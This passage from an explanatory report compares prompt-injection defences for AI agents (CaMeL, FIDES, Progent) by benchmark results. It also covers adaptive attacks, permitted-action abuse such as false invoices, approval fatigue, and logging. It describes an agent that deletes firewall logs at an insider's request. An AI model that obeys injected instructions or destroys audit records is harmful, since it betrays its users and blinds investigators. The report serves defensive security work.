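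Losing one task in twelve might be acceptable, but later tests found much larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a similar completion rate of 31%. The *SecureClaw* test used an adapted version of the software, and the original test used OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, so these differences may explain part of the gap.

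Tasks that can't be planned in advance are harder still. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing a result. Its own 60 tasks all require this, and they include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in. On these tasks, CaMeL let through no attacks, but it also completed no tasks with any of the four main models tested. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%.

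The zero is partly due to the test setup. The researchers told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which CaMeL relies on when it can't establish that a step is safe. Still, an assistant that often has to ask saves its user less time.

### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a placeholder and shows the planning model only the placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the data.

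If the next step may depend on text hidden from the planning model, a second model without tools can answer a narrow question about that text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence, which is too little to carry an instruction. A company could let the agent create a calendar event after a "yes", although a stranger could still cause an unwanted meeting to be added.

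With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack, according to the researchers, who judged the three successes recorded by the benchmark's automatic scoring to be errors. Without attacks, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 50% of tasks, averaged over the four task types, compared with 84% for an agent with no rules. A stronger model reduced the loss. On travel tasks, replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised the completion rate from 41% to 68%.

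Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and details of each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. It doesn't track where data came from. In one example, a user wants the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack. The rules allow the agent to read 20 emails and send a Slack message to the user. An injected request to forward the inbox fails because no rule allows the agent to send email.

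A language model writes Progent's rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker might fool this model too, so a separate program checks each proposed change using formal logic. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while those that add permissions need approval. Only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo tests added permissions.

| System | What the fixed check uses | Reported AgentDojo result | Change needed to the agent |
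|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Where data came from and who may read it | No successful attacks; 77% of tasks completed, against 84% undefended | Rebuild around an interpreter |
| FIDES | Trust labels and lists of readers | No successful attacks; about 50% of tasks completed, against 84% undefended | Replace the planning software |
| Progent | Tool names and details of the call | Attack success cut from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of completed tasks | None if tools go through a proxy |

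The completion rates aren't directly comparable, because CaMeL's come from tasks under attack and the tests used different models. Progent achieved its 1.0% rate with every new permission approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules and changes, that rate fell to zero.

Progent's simpler check also has a weakness that labels can address. If a user's contacts include Lily, a rule must either allow messages to Lily or forbid them. *Agent-Sentry* points out that allowing them lets through an attack that uses Lily's name, while forbidding them breaks legitimate tasks. Long tasks with many tools are also a problem. In *AgentDyn*, Progent let through fewer than 2% of attacks but completed only 3–25% of tasks when nobody was attacking.

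### A warning about fixed tests

In their June 2026 review, Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have validated these systems mainly on fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that filters that did well on such lists often failed against adaptive attackers. A fixed rule may be harder to beat, because the attacker has to do harm through a call that the rule permits. Narisetty and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

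Narisetty and colleagues tried to fool the model that writes Progent's rules by disguising the malicious action in their injections as a necessary, already approved step. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the disguised attacks did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

That result is weak evidence that Progent is strong. The disguise may have made the injection less forceful, so that the agent ignored it before Progent had to act. The test also used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only eight user tasks in each of three settings. Shi and colleagues had themselves tried adaptive attacks on Progent, with similarly low success rates, but neither team tested an attacker who uses only permitted actions.

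In the retest, the defence reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

### Harm within the rules

In the contract example, the stranger could ask for a false summary instead of the contract. The summary from CaMeL's quarantined model might then omit an urgent email or list a price as accepted when the supplier had rejected it. The assistant would send this summary to the manager, as the employee had asked. Such text-only attacks are explicitly outside CaMeL's scope, and Progent doesn't address them either.

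An attacker can also misuse a permitted action. A rule that lets an agent pay a supplier up to a fixed amount won't stop it from paying a false invoice that names a permitted supplier and an amount within the limit. Stricter rules could require every detail of the payment to come from a trusted source, but then the agent couldn't use the amount on an invoice and would be of little use for paying invoices.

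Labels are only as reliable as the software and people that assign them. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, that text gets the trusted label. Narisetty and colleagues also note that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A system meant to contain attacks should treat unlabeled data as untrusted.

Data can also leak indirectly. An observer may learn something from whether an agent makes a call, even if the call contains no secret. The DeepMind researchers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against CaMeL. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent such leaks either, because that would mean forbidding many ordinary actions after an agent has read confidential data.

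*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL and FIDES also assume the planning model and the tools are honest. Unless the provider signs the planning model's answer, a malicious router could break this assumption by changing it. The confidentiality rule could still stop the router from sending a contract to an unlisted address.

These systems do little against a jailbreak when the user wants only harmful text. The user's request is labeled as trusted and the harm is in the answer, so there is no tool call for the rules to block. Restrictions on tools can still limit a jailbroken agent that tries to attack other computers, but they can't remove harmful instructions the agent has already given the user.

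### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop a harmful action that the fixed rules permit. The Five Eyes agencies recommend it for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as sending data out of a network or deleting important records. System designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent, because an injection could persuade the agent that approval was unnecessary.

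*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. The service can prompt the user to confirm an action, or hand control to a person who can change the action's details before it runs. The second option is more useful when an action is mostly right, such as an email with the correct attachment but the wrong recipient.

Frequent requests make approval less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. This shows how routine approval has become, though it doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of those commands were probably safe. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic mode the default on most plans after finding that it did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested.

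*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without review, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a user who sees only the name of a script can't tell which files it will change.

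A company can make reviewers more likely to catch an attack by asking for approval only before serious actions. It can also show them an email's recipient and attachment directly from the tool call, because the model's description could repeat the attacker's false story, such as a claim about an audit. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to target the approval step itself, by tiring reviewers with requests or producing summaries that look harmless.

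### Keeping a record and undoing the damage

When prevention fails, an organisation needs to know what the agent read, what it did and which data it used. The Five Eyes agencies recommend recording tool calls and retrieved information, and running agents where they can't write to the logs. They also recommend that a person review any request to delete a log.

Their guidance illustrates the danger with an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, destroying evidence that investigators might need later.

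Detailed logs can be huge and repetitive, and may contain copies of the confidential data that the organisation is trying to protect. In the contract example, a useful record would link the attempted message to the stranger's email and show which rule blocked it. Staff could then search for the same email in other mailboxes.

The agencies also advise keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return a system to a known good state. This can restore a deleted file or a changed setting, but it can't take back a contract that has been sent to a stranger. Prior approval therefore matters most for actions that can't be undone.

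### What a customer can do alone

Most of these measures apply to tools and accounts, so a customer can use them without access to a hosted model's parameters or internal signals. How much the customer can do depends mainly on who runs the software that carries out the tool calls.

| Measure | Customer runs the agent and rents the model | Customer buys a finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | Yes, if the assistant works with narrower account permissions |
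| Limits on destinations | Yes | Partly, through the customer's mail server and other systems |
| Separate models for planning and reading | Yes | Only if the vendor builds it in |
| Rules for each tool call | Yes | Only where the customer can put a proxy in front of the tools |
| Human approval | Yes | Only where the product or a connected system offers it |
| Logs and recovery | Yes | Yes for the customer's own systems, but the vendor holds the rest |

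Of the three systems, Progent's proxy comes closest to something a customer can add alone. The customer routes the agent's connections to the model and tools through the proxy, without changing the agent's code. Shi and colleagues caution that the proxy can't control tools built into the agent, because those calls never pass through it. A buyer should therefore find out which actions a finished assistant performs with built-in tools.

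A customer that builds its own agent could also use CaMeL's separation to keep data away from the provider. The planning model needs only the employee's request, so it could be a powerful hosted model, while a smaller model on the customer's machines reads the emails. Willison points out that the planning model's provider would then never receive the tools' results. The customer would still have to maintain the rules and the smaller model, which may be too much work if it chose a hosted service to avoid such maintenance.
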